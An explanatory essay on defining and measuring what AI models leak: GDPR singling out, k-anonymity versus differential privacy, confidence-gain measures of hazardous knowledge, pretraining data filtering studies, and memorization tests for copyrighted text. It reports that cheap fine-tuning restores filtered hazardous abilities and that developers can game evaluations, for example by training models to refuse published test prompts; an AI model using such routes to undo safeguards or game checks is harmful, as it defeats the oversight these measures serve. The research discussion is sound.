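The GDPR mentions singling someone out as one way of identifying them, but doesn't define it precisely. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) proposes a mathematical definition. In this definition, an attacker sees something computed from a data set, such as a table of statistics or a trained model, and writes a description. The description isolates a person if it matches exactly one record in the data.

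Isolation alone is weak evidence of leakage, because an attacker who has seen nothing can often manage it. Suppose the data set contains n people drawn independently from a large population, and a fraction w of that population fits the description. Then:

chance of matching exactly one person = n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1)

The chance of matching exactly one person is highest when w is 1/n. The formula then becomes (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. For example, in a group of 365 people, "born on 3 May" has about a 37% chance of matching exactly one person, if birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The table shows how the chance changes with the description in a data set of 10,000 people.

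| Share of the population that fits | Expected matches in the data | Chance of exactly one match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 5 billion | 0.000002 | 2 in a million |

Cohen and Nissim count an attack as singling out only if it isolates someone with a description so rare that a blind guess would almost never succeed. An attacker who regularly isolates people with descriptions that fit one person in 5 billion must be learning something from the data.

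### Why k-anonymity fails and differential privacy doesn't

k-anonymity is a common way to protect a table before releasing it or training a model on it. As Rijo (2026) defines it in *Explaining k-anonymity*, every record must share its combination of indirectly identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others. Software usually achieves this by replacing exact values with ranges, such as an age of 34 with "30 to 39".

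Suppose a hospital releases a table of 10,000 patients with k = 5 and 30 attributes, and one group of five patients has the same range for every attribute. If half the population falls within each range, and the attributes are independent, only about one person in a billion fits all 30. An attacker can read these ranges off the table and knows that exactly five patients in it match them.

To isolate one of the five patients, the attacker adds an unrelated condition that one person in five meets, such as a phone number ending in 0 or 1. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For larger groups, with a correspondingly rarer condition, the chance falls towards 37%. The complete description fits about one person in 5 billion, so a blind guess would have had only a two-in-a-million chance of isolating anyone. The ranges in the table raised that chance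 to about 41%.

Differential privacy (DP), which limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, rules this out. If the hospital had left a patient out, the attacker would have written the description without any help from her record, so the chance of it matching her would be at most w. Including her can raise this to at most e^ε × w + δ. Adding up over all n patients gives:

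chance of singling someone out ≤ n × (e^ε × w + δ)

With 10,000 patients and a description that fits one person in 5 billion, if δ is negligible, the limit is about five in a million at ε = 1 and about 0.6% at ε = 8, still far below 41%. δ has to be much smaller than 1/n, since a δ of 10⁻⁵ would add 10 percentage points to the limit.

The Article 29 Working Party had concluded the opposite in 2014, that k-anonymity eliminates the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not". The EDPB still referred regulators to the 2014 opinion in 2024, although it also named differential privacy as a technique they should look for.

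A defender of k-anonymity could reply that nobody learns who a patient is from an arbitrary condition on her phone number. Cohen and Nissim answer that singling out can lead to greater harm even where isolating a record is harmless in itself. The defender's point still has some legal force, because under the Board's draft guidelines being able to isolate a record is a reason for further analysis and doesn't settle whether the data is personal. But the mathematics shows that k-anonymity can't support the claim the Working Party made for it.

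### A lucky guess, a falsehood and a famous birthday

Suppose a chatbot gives the correct birthday of a private person whose birthday never appeared in its training data. A model that guesses will be right about once in 365 times, so this isn't leakage, and Cohen and Nissim's baseline discounts it too. The two conditions in the EDPB's opinion are broader, covering personal data about anyone whose data the developer used, even if the fact obtained wasn't in the training data. Read literally, they could cover a correct guess about someone whose name was in the data but whose birthday wasn't. The EDPB's draft guidelines give more support for excluding lucky guesses, since the EDPB asks there whether a technique's answers are reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently.

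A false statement about a person can be personal data even if nothing leaked. If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a real teacher, the description matches no record, so it singles nobody out. But the statement is still about an identifiable woman, and the Board says that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. She can therefore have a data protection complaint about the output. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such inventions, and Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models made false statements about facts they hadn't learned. If the chatbot was instead repeating a false newspaper story from its training data, it did leak the story, because leakage depends on whether the story was in the data, not on whether it was true.

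Anyone can look up a president's birthday, so a model that repeats it does no harm and adds almost nothing to what people could already learn about her. Cohen and Nissim's definition doesn't fit this case well, because its baseline is an attacker who knows about the population in general but not about particular people. A per-record differential privacy guarantee wouldn't stop the model from learning the date, since it appears in a great many records.

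Under the GDPR, however, public information about a living person is still personal data. If a model learned the president's birthday in training and reliably gives it when asked, the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries is close to 100% for at least one person. Applied literally, the Board's test would mean that almost no capable general-purpose chatbot is anonymous. A specialised model, such as one that predicts hospital admissions from a few measurements, has a much better chance of passing. Because the test gives only a yes-or-no answer, it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that reveals only famous people's birthdays from one that reveals private phone numbers.

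## Leakage of hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge causes harm through what it enables a reader to do, regardless of the model's wording. The natural measure is therefore how much the model adds to what that reader already knew. This differs slightly from how much the model reveals about its training data, because a working procedure for making a pathogen more dangerous is just as harmful whether it appeared in the training data or the model derived it.

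### Why the other measures miss it

Extraction tests, even near-verbatim ones, check for the original wording, so they miss a paraphrased procedure. They can also flag a model for reproducing several pages of a virology textbook, even if those pages wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

A model may also learn things that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained language models only on the outcomes of individual coin flips, and the models could then report whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on input-output pairs from a function could define the function. These tasks are much simpler than reconstructing a laboratory procedure, but the results show that deleting every document that states a fact doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning it.

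Differential privacy (DP) doesn't help much either, because its guarantee weakens with every record that repeats a fact. If a thousand documents state the fact and ε is 2 for each, the combined ε is 2,000, which is too weak a bound to be useful. DP could stop a model from learning a procedure that appears in a single document. But it only limits how much the model can differ from one trained without that document, and both models may be able to output the procedure if the other documents are enough to infer it.

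### Measuring a gain in confidence

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a graded measure that doesn't depend on wording. They start with a question whose answer the developer wants to withhold and compare a reader's confidence in that answer before and after using the model:

impermissible information leakage = confidence after × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before)

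The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final confidence makes the first rise count 100 times as much. This seems right, since a reader who is 0.9% sure of an answer can do little with it.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, of which only A is correct and hazardous, and a reader initially gives each a 25% chance. The table shows the leakage, in bits, from five possible replies. The last column sums the same formula over all four answers.

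| Reply | Confidence in A, B, C, D afterwards | Leakage (A only) | Sum over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Rules out C and D | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Suggests A | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Establishes A | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Wrongly convinces the reader of B | 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 |

Averaging the last column over the model's possible replies gives mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Glukhov and colleagues reject it because it counts a change of belief in any direction. A reader who becomes certain of the harmless answer B has learned nothing dangerous, yet mutual information scores this as highly as full disclosure. Their measure, expected impermissible information leakage, averages the formula over the possible replies but includes only the forbidden answers.

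The expected value can reveal leakage that a yes-or-no test on outputs misses. For example, a model that states A in 10% of its replies and otherwise returns nothing has an expected leakage of 0.2 bits for one query. Another model that never states A but always rules out C and D leaks 0.5 bits. A test for forbidden outputs would flag only the first model, which leaks less.

To estimate leakage, Glukhov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions and a second language model that stands in for the reader. They record the probability this model assigns to the correct answer before and after it sees the first model's reply. This discounts whatever the reader already knew, so a reply that contains only what an expert knows leaks nothing to that expert, though it could leak a great deal to a beginner. The result therefore depends on which reader the evaluator assumes.

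Another, more basic limitation is that the measure captures confidence in an answer but not the ability to act on it. Someone who knows every step of a procedure may still lack the equipment or manual skill to carry it out. Two questions can also have the same leakage in bits even if one answer is a minor detail and the other is the step at which most people fail.

### A limit over many queries

A developer can turn the measure into a guarantee by choosing a maximum, ε, for the expected leakage over k queries. The limit has to hold for the worst possible choice of queries and for every reader in a specified group, each with their own starting beliefs. (This ε is a quantity of information and not the ε of differential privacy, although Glukhov and colleagues drew on DP for the idea.)

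If each reply on its own leaks at most ε, they prove that k queries chosen in advance leak at most:

k × ε + a term for the dependence between replies

The extra term is necessary because two replies can be informative together even when each is useless alone. For example, one reply might be a random number and the other the sum of that number and the answer. The term is zero if the replies are independent once the reader's beliefs are taken into account.

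The model that states A one time in ten has no such dependence. Ten queries give a 65% chance of seeing A at least once, so the expected leakage is 1.3 bits, within the limit of 10 × 0.2 = 2 bits. The model that always rules out C and D leaks 0.5 bits even after ten queries, because every answer gives the same information. It therefore leaks more than the other model over one or two queries, but less from the third query onwards. As with extraction, ranking the models requires assuming a query budget.

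Answering only some of the time is in fact the defence that Glukhov and colleagues analyse. The software passes on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty message, where:

t = ε ÷ the most that any single reply could leak

In the example, a reply can leak up to 2 bits, so a limit of 0.2 bits allows the model to answer 10% of the time. To keep the total at 0.2 bits, the answer rate t has to fall to 1% over ten queries and 0.1% over 100. The model must also choose at random when to send an empty message, because refusing only when the reader was on the right track would reveal information.

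The mechanism is much less useful to legitimate users. For any question it covers, its usefulness falls in proportion to t, so in the example a legitimate user gets an answer at most 10% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for all mechanisms that meet the guarantee. It implies that a model can be very useful to a legitimate user only if what she wants to know is sufficiently separate from the forbidden answer, or if the replies make a malicious reader more confident of harmless answers. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may want exactly the same fact, and no choice of mechanism removes that conflict.

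I doubt anyone could apply this guarantee as it stands to a general-purpose chatbot.

To use the mechanism, a developer would have to list the forbidden questions and answers, estimate what every plausible attacker already believes, and know how many accounts one person controls. The mechanism also offers no protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave it out. For open-weight models, developers have instead tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights.

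### Removing hazardous text before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and removed biological material from the data for some of them. Software searched every document for terms taken from a collection of relevant scientific papers. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main training data. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and put back those it judged harmless.

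O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless. Many of these questions can be guessed without knowing the biology, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right when chance is 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

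Fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Although filtering had removed hazardous facts, the models could still understand and use such facts when they appeared in the prompt. They did well on questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer.

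That may be less worrying than it sounds, because someone who already has the abstract needs the model less. It could even be useful to a company hosting a chatbot, which could give trusted users a version connected to a database of the removed material.

The resistance to fine-tuning is also less impressive given how little it costs to fine-tune for that long. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such a run costs about $50 in computing time for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to use it.

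Another 2025 experiment shows how much the choice of scale matters. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because chance is 25% and the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above chance. Both descriptions are correct, but the unfiltered model knew so little that the result is little evidence about a model that scores 80%.

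### Filtering in larger and more specialised models

Hazardous information may take up only a few lines of an otherwise harmless document, so filtering whole documents either misses it or discards a lot of good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show any real danger.

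The effect of filtering was measured as lost training computation. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, and the token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

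Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about medicine, although the target is text that makes a model better at medicine. The two mostly coincide in their experiments, but some training text can improve a skill without mentioning the subject.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as chatbots learn from text. Such models can help design medicines, but could also help design pathogens. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein's function. The score measured how well the predicted ranking matched laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match.

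Without filtering, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral proteins. When the training data contained no viral proteins, the gap was only 0.071. On other proteins, the gap was the same in both cases. These are averages, and the effect of filtering varied a lot by viral family. The largest model showed a clear loss only on retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability for less than $80, although the cost rose with model size.

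These scores measure what a model can predict, and Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to convert a change in them into a change in biological risk.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported a similar comparison for a model near the frontier. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and tested the model's ability to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from the company's own test:

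| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Each model could try a task three times (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but anyone with the weights can make more attempts.

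Maier also reports that Moonshot said it hadn't set out to train a hacking model, and attributed the ability to security-related material mixed into its general training data and its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks. Most of the ability remained, which isn't surprising because finding a flaw in a program draws on much the same skills as writing and debugging one. Facts about particular pathogens are probably easier to remove, because they are concentrated in documents that a filter can recognise.

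Outsiders can test the released model, as the US standards agency NIST did with Kimi K3, which scored 32% on a different test, ExploitBench. But without the unfiltered version, they can't measure what the removal achieved. Most developers disclose even less. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological content from the training data of an open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about this part of their work.

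A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. Removing every copy of a text prevents the model from memorizing it, but the model might still piece together a hazardous procedure from other texts or acquire a hazardous skill from ordinary code. A useful report would give test scores for models trained with and without filtering, and say how much effort it takes to restore what the filter removed.

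### What each threshold cuts

Developers and researchers already use several cut-offs for hazardous knowledge, and they apply them to quite different quantities.

| Threshold | Quantity it cuts |
|---|---|
| Developers' capability thresholds | How much the model could help someone cause serious harm |
| Moonshot's rule for releasing weights | Hacking ability compared with that of existing models |
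| The filter used by Chen and colleagues | A classifier's harmfulness score for each document |
| Tiers of viral data | The kind of virus a protein comes from |
| The limit proposed by Glukhov and colleagues | Expected gain in confidence over a number of queries |

Capability thresholds are the definitions most closely tied to the harm itself. O'Brien and colleagues quote several examples from 2025. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that a coming version of Gemini might reach the company's critical level for helping novices.

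In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the companies applied protections without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. They acted because they were uncertain about the model's ability, so a better test could change the outcome even if the model stayed the same. These thresholds also cover more than leakage, since a model could help someone with planning or troubleshooting without drawing much on any particular hazardous document.

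Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). This rule is relative, so a model can meet it however dangerous it is, provided that a more capable one already exists. The permitted level rises with every new frontier model. More capable models are mostly closed, and their developers can monitor users and block accounts. This weakens the argument for such a rule, which is that a release adds little risk if attackers can already use something better.

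A filter's threshold is easier to apply because it needs only the data. Chen and colleagues removed documents with a harmfulness score above 0.939, a value they chose by comparing the loss of harmful knowledge with the loss of useful knowledge. But a classifier's score can be a poor predictor of what a model will learn. When Chen and colleagues added a second classifier that had scored best on artificial test documents, the resulting filter slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge.

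Biological data can be sorted into tiers by category instead of by score. For their experiments, Maiwald and colleagues defined six tiers, each a subset of the one before: all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms; all viral proteins; proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi); proteins from viruses that infect humans; proteins from pathogens of particular concern; and proteins from influenza A. Doni Bloomfield and colleagues have separately proposed controls on pathogen data that could be misused.

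In the model with 650 million weights, extending the filter from human-infecting viruses to the widest tier removed 42 times as many proteins but did only 1.6 times as much damage to the model's predictions of viral sequences. Narrow restrictions may therefore achieve much of the effect while hindering research less. Filtering out some viral families also had little effect on the model's performance on the others, which suggests that a model needs data from a family to become good at it.

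This is encouraging for proposals to restrict data, because restoring the missing ability requires the same data. But most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so new restrictions would mainly protect data that researchers have yet to publish.

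## Yes-or-no tests and graded measures on the same cases

A definition that suits a novel can fail for a phone number, and two definitions can disagree even about the novel. Six invented cases bring out most of the disagreements:

1. Chapter: given the opening of a chapter from a copyrighted novel, a model outputs the remaining 4,000 tokens exactly in one attempt out of 1,000.
2. Faint passage: the model gives 50 tokens of another novel a probability of 10⁻²¹. No passage in the matched control book exceeds 10⁻²⁴.
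3. Phone number: a private person's number, with seven unpredictable digits, appears in one training record. Asked for it by her name, the model gives it once in a million tries.
4. Paraphrase: on request, the model retells a scene from a novel sentence by sentence, keeping the characters and events but changing nearly all the words.
5. Stock phrase: given the start of a phrase found in thousands of books, the model supplies the other ten tokens 90% of the time.
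6. Procedure: 10,000 training documents describe a dangerous laboratory procedure, each in its own words, and the model explains it correctly whenever someone asks.

### The verdicts

No court or regulator has ruled on these cases, so the legal rows are predictions. A dash means the definition doesn't concern that kind of content, and "not shown" means the test supports no claim either way.

| Yes-or-no definition | Chapter | Faint passage | Phone number | Paraphrase | Stock phrase | Procedure |
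|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with greedy decoding | Can't tell | Almost certainly no | Almost certainly no | No | Yes | No |
| Memorized, judged against matched controls | Yes | Yes | Depends on controls | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Extractably memorized, with 100,000 queries | Yes | No | No | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Output infringes US copyright, leaving fair use aside | Yes | No output to judge | No | Possibly | No | No |
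| Weights contain a copy, by Lemley and Cooper's test | Depends on decoding | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Model contains personal data, by the EDPB's conditions | – | – | Unclear | – | – | – |

The graded figures assume that each novel appears in only one training record and that δ in differential privacy (DP) is negligible. The second row gives the smallest k for which near access-freeness (NAF) would permit the output.

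| Graded definition | Chapter | Faint passage | Phone number | Paraphrase | Stock phrase | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction probability per attempt | 0.1% | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in a million | About 0 | 90% | About 0 |
| Bits above a model that never saw the record | Over 4,000 | At least 10 | 3.3 | Probably many | About 0 | About 0 |
| Highest extraction probability under DP, ε = 2 per record | About 0 | About 0 | 0.7 in a million | Very low | No limit | No limit |
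| Reader's gain in confidence | – | – | About 0 from one query | – | 0 | Large for a beginner, none for an expert |

### Why the definitions disagree

An extraction probability of 0.1% means something quite different for a 4,000-token chapter than for a 50-token passage. If the model is equally unsure at every point in the chapter, each token has a probability of about 99.8%, and the model has about a 92% chance of reproducing a typical 50-token stretch given the text before it. Attempts would reproduce an average of about 580 tokens, or 430 words, before departing from the book, which is more than *The Nation* took from Gerald Ford's memoirs. Most of these attempts would still count as failures because they don't reproduce the whole chapter. Greedy decoding would return the whole chapter, since it always picks the most likely token.

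Nearly all the uncertainty could instead lie in the first token. Then 999 attempts might contain nothing from the chapter and greedy decoding would miss it, but a user who typed the right first word would get all of it. Extraction probability is a graded measure of how often the full text appears, but it ignores partial matches, so both models get the same score.

Definitions about the weights and definitions about outputs give different verdicts on the faint passage. It is at least 1,000 times more probable than anything in the control, which is good evidence of memorization, but nobody will ever see the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues measure the strength of such evidence by how many orders of magnitude a passage lies above the cut-off, which here is three. This measure is also graded, but it tracks how sure one can be that the model memorized the passage, not how likely the passage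 is to come out. The verdict on memorization also depends on the control. A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with the same probability wouldn't count as memorized, because it would have to exceed that book's cut-off of 10⁻²¹.

For the phone number, the disagreement is mostly about the query budget. The chance of seeing the number at least once is about 10% with 100,000 queries, 63% with a million and 95% with three million. The EDPB's conditions don't specify a budget.

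The paraphrase scores about zero on every test that compares wording, yet it may be the second-clearest infringement, after the chapter. Haviv and colleagues explain that US copyright protection can be "thick" or "thin", depending on how much original expression a work contains. A novel with well-developed characters has thick protection, so a thorough rewording can infringe if it takes the characters, their relationships and the structure of the story. A news article that mainly reports facts has thin protection, which covers only near-identical copying. The same degree of rewording could therefore infringe a novel's copyright but not an article's, and counting changed tokens would not distinguish the two cases.

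The stock phrase shows the opposite error. Greedy decoding returns it every time, and it has the highest extraction probability in the table, but short phrases are easy to predict. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia at a strict false-positive rate, they needed a probability above 0.95 to call a ten-token continuation memorized, but only about 0.000009 for a 50-token one. At 90%, the stock phrase falls below the ten-token threshold. Even a phrase that passed might not matter legally. Lemley and Cooper note that models often memorize a book's copyright notice and nothing else from the book, because many books carry the same notice, and that this wouldn't infringe.

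If 10,000 training documents describe the procedure, removing one barely changes the model, so the model easily satisfies NAF and DP sets no useful limit. Only the gain in confidence reflects the danger. That gain is smaller for someone who could find one of the documents with a search engine.

### The case for grading

The main argument for grading is that small chances add up. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of disclosing a phone number, 100 million relevant queries should produce:

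expected leaks = 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing, and a developer who recorded the result as "no leakage" would have missed all 100.

Expected values add even when the queries aren't independent, so the multiplication is sound. But it gives only the average number of leaks, not how they are distributed. Every wording of the question might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, or one wording in a million might cause a leak every time. Both give 100 leaks on average, but in the second case the developer could prevent all of them by blocking one prompt.

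The weakest premise is that anyone knows the number of relevant queries. Researchers measure extraction with prompts chosen to draw out training data, and most users type something else. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for unintended reproduction, and say that researchers rarely study how often it happens and understand it poorly. Haviv and colleagues cite a similar caution from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini that extraction attacks don't reflect average behaviour. Multiplying a laboratory probability by a chatbot's total traffic could easily overstate the number of leaks by several orders of magnitude.

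Some of the 100 disclosures wouldn't be leakage either, because a model that invented seven random digits would produce the right number about ten times in 100 million attempts. The argument also assumes that harm grows with the number of disclosures, which is roughly true of lost book sales. But someone who receives the phone number usually can't tell it from the 999,999 wrong ones, so most of the 100 disclosures may do little harm, unless the recipient is a stalker willing to dial many numbers. For a dangerous procedure, the first disclosure to a capable attacker may do nearly all the damage.

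Another argument is that a cut-off separates similar cases. If it is set at 0.1%, a passage with a 0.11% chance of appearing counts as extracted and one with a 0.09% chance doesn't, although it takes about 2,700 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first and about 3,300 to have the same chance of seeing the second. The cut-off also treats the 0.11% passage the same as one that appears every time. This complaint is fair as far as information is concerned, because readers can apply any cut-off to reported probabilities but can't recover the probabilities from yes-or-no results.

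Graded scores change with the extraction method just as yes-or-no verdicts do, although supporters of grading also raise this as an objection to the verdicts. In their work on near-verbatim text, Cooper and colleagues found passages that had no chance of appearing verbatim but a more than 85% chance of appearing with small changes. A graded measure that counted only verbatim matches would have given these passages a score of zero, which is as misleading as a "no". A number does give some idea of how close the verdict was. A passage at 0.09% may well cross the line with a better prompt, whereas the faint passage's probability would have to rise by 18 orders of magnitude.

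### The case for a line

People who train or use models want to know in advance what the law forbids. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules, whose content the authorities settle before anyone acts, with standards, whose content a judge supplies afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards are harder for people to interpret when they decide what to do, and for judges to apply later. People are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out how it applies to them.

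Suppose a regulator spends $9 million choosing a cut-off for leakage and a way to test for it, and then $100,000 to check each model. If the law instead required only that leakage be "insignificant", developers might spend $1 million per model on lawyers and experts. The two approaches cost the same for ten models, and the cut-off is cheaper for any larger number. But if there are only three or four models a year, and new extraction methods make each cut-off obsolete within two years, the savings might never cover the initial $9 million.

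Kaplow's argument supports settling the law in advance, but that law need not be a yes-or-no test. A published scale of payments that rises with extraction probability would also be a rule in his sense, and developers could calculate what they owed. The EDPB's "insignificant" likelihood test gives little notice, even though its answer is yes or no. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also separates the timing of a law from its precision, meaning how finely it distinguishes kinds of conduct. A finely graded scale can therefore have the advantages of a rule, although it takes more work to write and apply than a single threshold.

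Testing against a threshold can take less computation than producing a graded measure. The beam search that Cooper and colleagues use for near-verbatim text has an optional shortcut that abandons a passage once the search can no longer establish the minimum probability, but someone who needs an estimate for every passage can't use it. A threshold also makes a judge's decision easier. If two experts estimate 0.4% and 3%, a judge applying a 0.1% threshold doesn't have to choose between them, because both estimates exceed it.

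Equal treatment is a more doubtful advantage of a fixed line. A court using one can't demand more of an unpopular company than of a popular one, but it also treats authors on the same side of the line alike, even when the model has leaked a few sentences from one and a whole book from the other. Graded measures can also be unequal, because how much leakage a plaintiff can prove depends partly on how much she can spend on extracting text. Her spending matters under a fixed line too when her evidence falls just short of it.

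The strongest argument for a yes-or-no test is that people have the same rights however improbable a violation was. A woman whose phone number reaches a stalker is harmed even if the odds were a million to one. Copyright owners have a similar claim about copies that nobody uses. Lemley and Cooper cite *Thoroughbred Software v. Dice* (2007), in which the Sixth Circuit calculated damages for unused copies of software. A developer could still argue that such a copy is trivial, but Lemley and Cooper also cite an empirical study by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz, which found that this argument usually fails.

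One reply is that probability matters much more before a disclosure than after it. A regulator can use a small probability to decide which models need more testing, and a court can still award the woman full damages if her number gets out. This reply is less helpful for the faint passage, which will never be disclosed. Whether its author has lost anything depends on what the right protects. If it forbids storing her text, the probability of output is irrelevant, but if it forbids giving her text to other people, there has been no violation. The Ninth Circuit leaned towards the second view in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital* (2013), remarking that merely storing material no one could access is unlikely to infringe. But it was interpreting a different part of the statute, about online hosting services.

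### What lies between the bounds

Extraction tests give a lower bound on leakage, and a differential privacy (DP) guarantee gives an upper bound. A test can therefore show that a model is above a threshold, and a guarantee can show that it is below, but if the threshold falls between the two bounds, neither shows which side the model is on.

Suppose the line for a phone number is a 0.1% chance of extraction with one final guess, the guarantee is ε = 2 per record, and testers have extracted nothing. The upper limit depends on how many records contain the number:

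| Records containing the number | Upper limit under DP | Verdict against a line at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007% | Below |
| 4 | 0.03% | Below |
| 5 | 0.22% | Undetermined |
| 7 | 12% | Undetermined |
| 9 | None | Undetermined |

The true figure for nine records might be close to zero or close to 100%, and the two measurements don't show which is more likely. In experiments, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from their privately fine-tuned models, even where the privacy guarantee was too weak to rule anything out, but Diwan and colleagues extracted repeated passages from VaultGemma after Google's test had found no memorization.

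Researchers can sometimes measure the part of the gap that comes from the estimate itself. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues calculated a lower bound of about 1% on the near-verbatim probability, which was about 89% of their estimate from 10,000 random samples. So the remaining uncertainty can be small when the prompt and the definition of a match are fixed. Most of the gap comes from prompts and decoding methods that nobody has tried.

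The bounds can also cover different kinds of leakage, because DP accounts for paraphrases and extraction tests don't. If a model revealed a patient's diagnosis in new words, even a perfect search for the original text would miss it, so the gap between the bounds would remain.

### Ways to game a number

Whoever chooses the unit can change the result without changing the model. For the evenly uncertain chapter, a defendant could truthfully report an extraction probability of 0.1% per chapter, and the plaintiff 92% per 50-token passage. Similarly, with DP, if a document fills four training sequences and ε is 2 per sequence, the document's guarantee is ε = 8. A developer who used sequences half as long could still advertise ε = 2, but the document's guarantee would weaken to ε = 16.

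The choice of text and prompts gives even more freedom to shift the result. Lemley and Cooper report estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training data, depending on the model, data set and extraction method. A developer can lower the average by including many obscure documents, and a plaintiff can raise it by testing short phrases. If the prompts are public, the developer can also train the model to refuse exactly those prompts.

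Matched controls prevent some of these tricks, but a developer can still manipulate the result by choosing what the control text includes. Cooper and colleagues used Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the control for *The Hunger Games*, and it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A developer who left those quotations in would get a much higher cut-off, which would make the model appear to have memorized less. Some works, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, have no close control because their author is dead and can't write new ones. Researchers then have to use other mysteries or general prose, and Cooper and colleagues say they should qualify their claims accordingly.

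A developer would prefer a query budget of 100,000, which makes the phone number non-extractable, while the woman's lawyer would prefer three million. Neither figure is wrong, because the budget describes an assumed attacker rather than the model.

Yes-or-no tests are open to the same manipulation, since they usually apply a cut-off to a number. The cut-off also distorts developers' incentives in a way that a graded measure doesn't. With a cut-off of 0.1%, a developer can change the result by lowering a passage's extraction probability from 0.11% to 0.09%, but not by lowering another's from 90% to 1%, although the second change prevents far more copying.

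### Which notion fits which content

For novels, songs and articles, the best measure of what text users could obtain is the probability of extracting each passage near-verbatim, together with how much of the work those passages cover. This measure includes copies with small changes, which readers would still recognize, and comparison with matched controls excludes stock phrases. It works only for close copies. For paraphrases, substantial similarity is vague but still the better test, because someone has to judge which characters and plot elements the law protects. If the legal question is whether the weights store the text at all, the comparison with controls is more relevant than any query budget.

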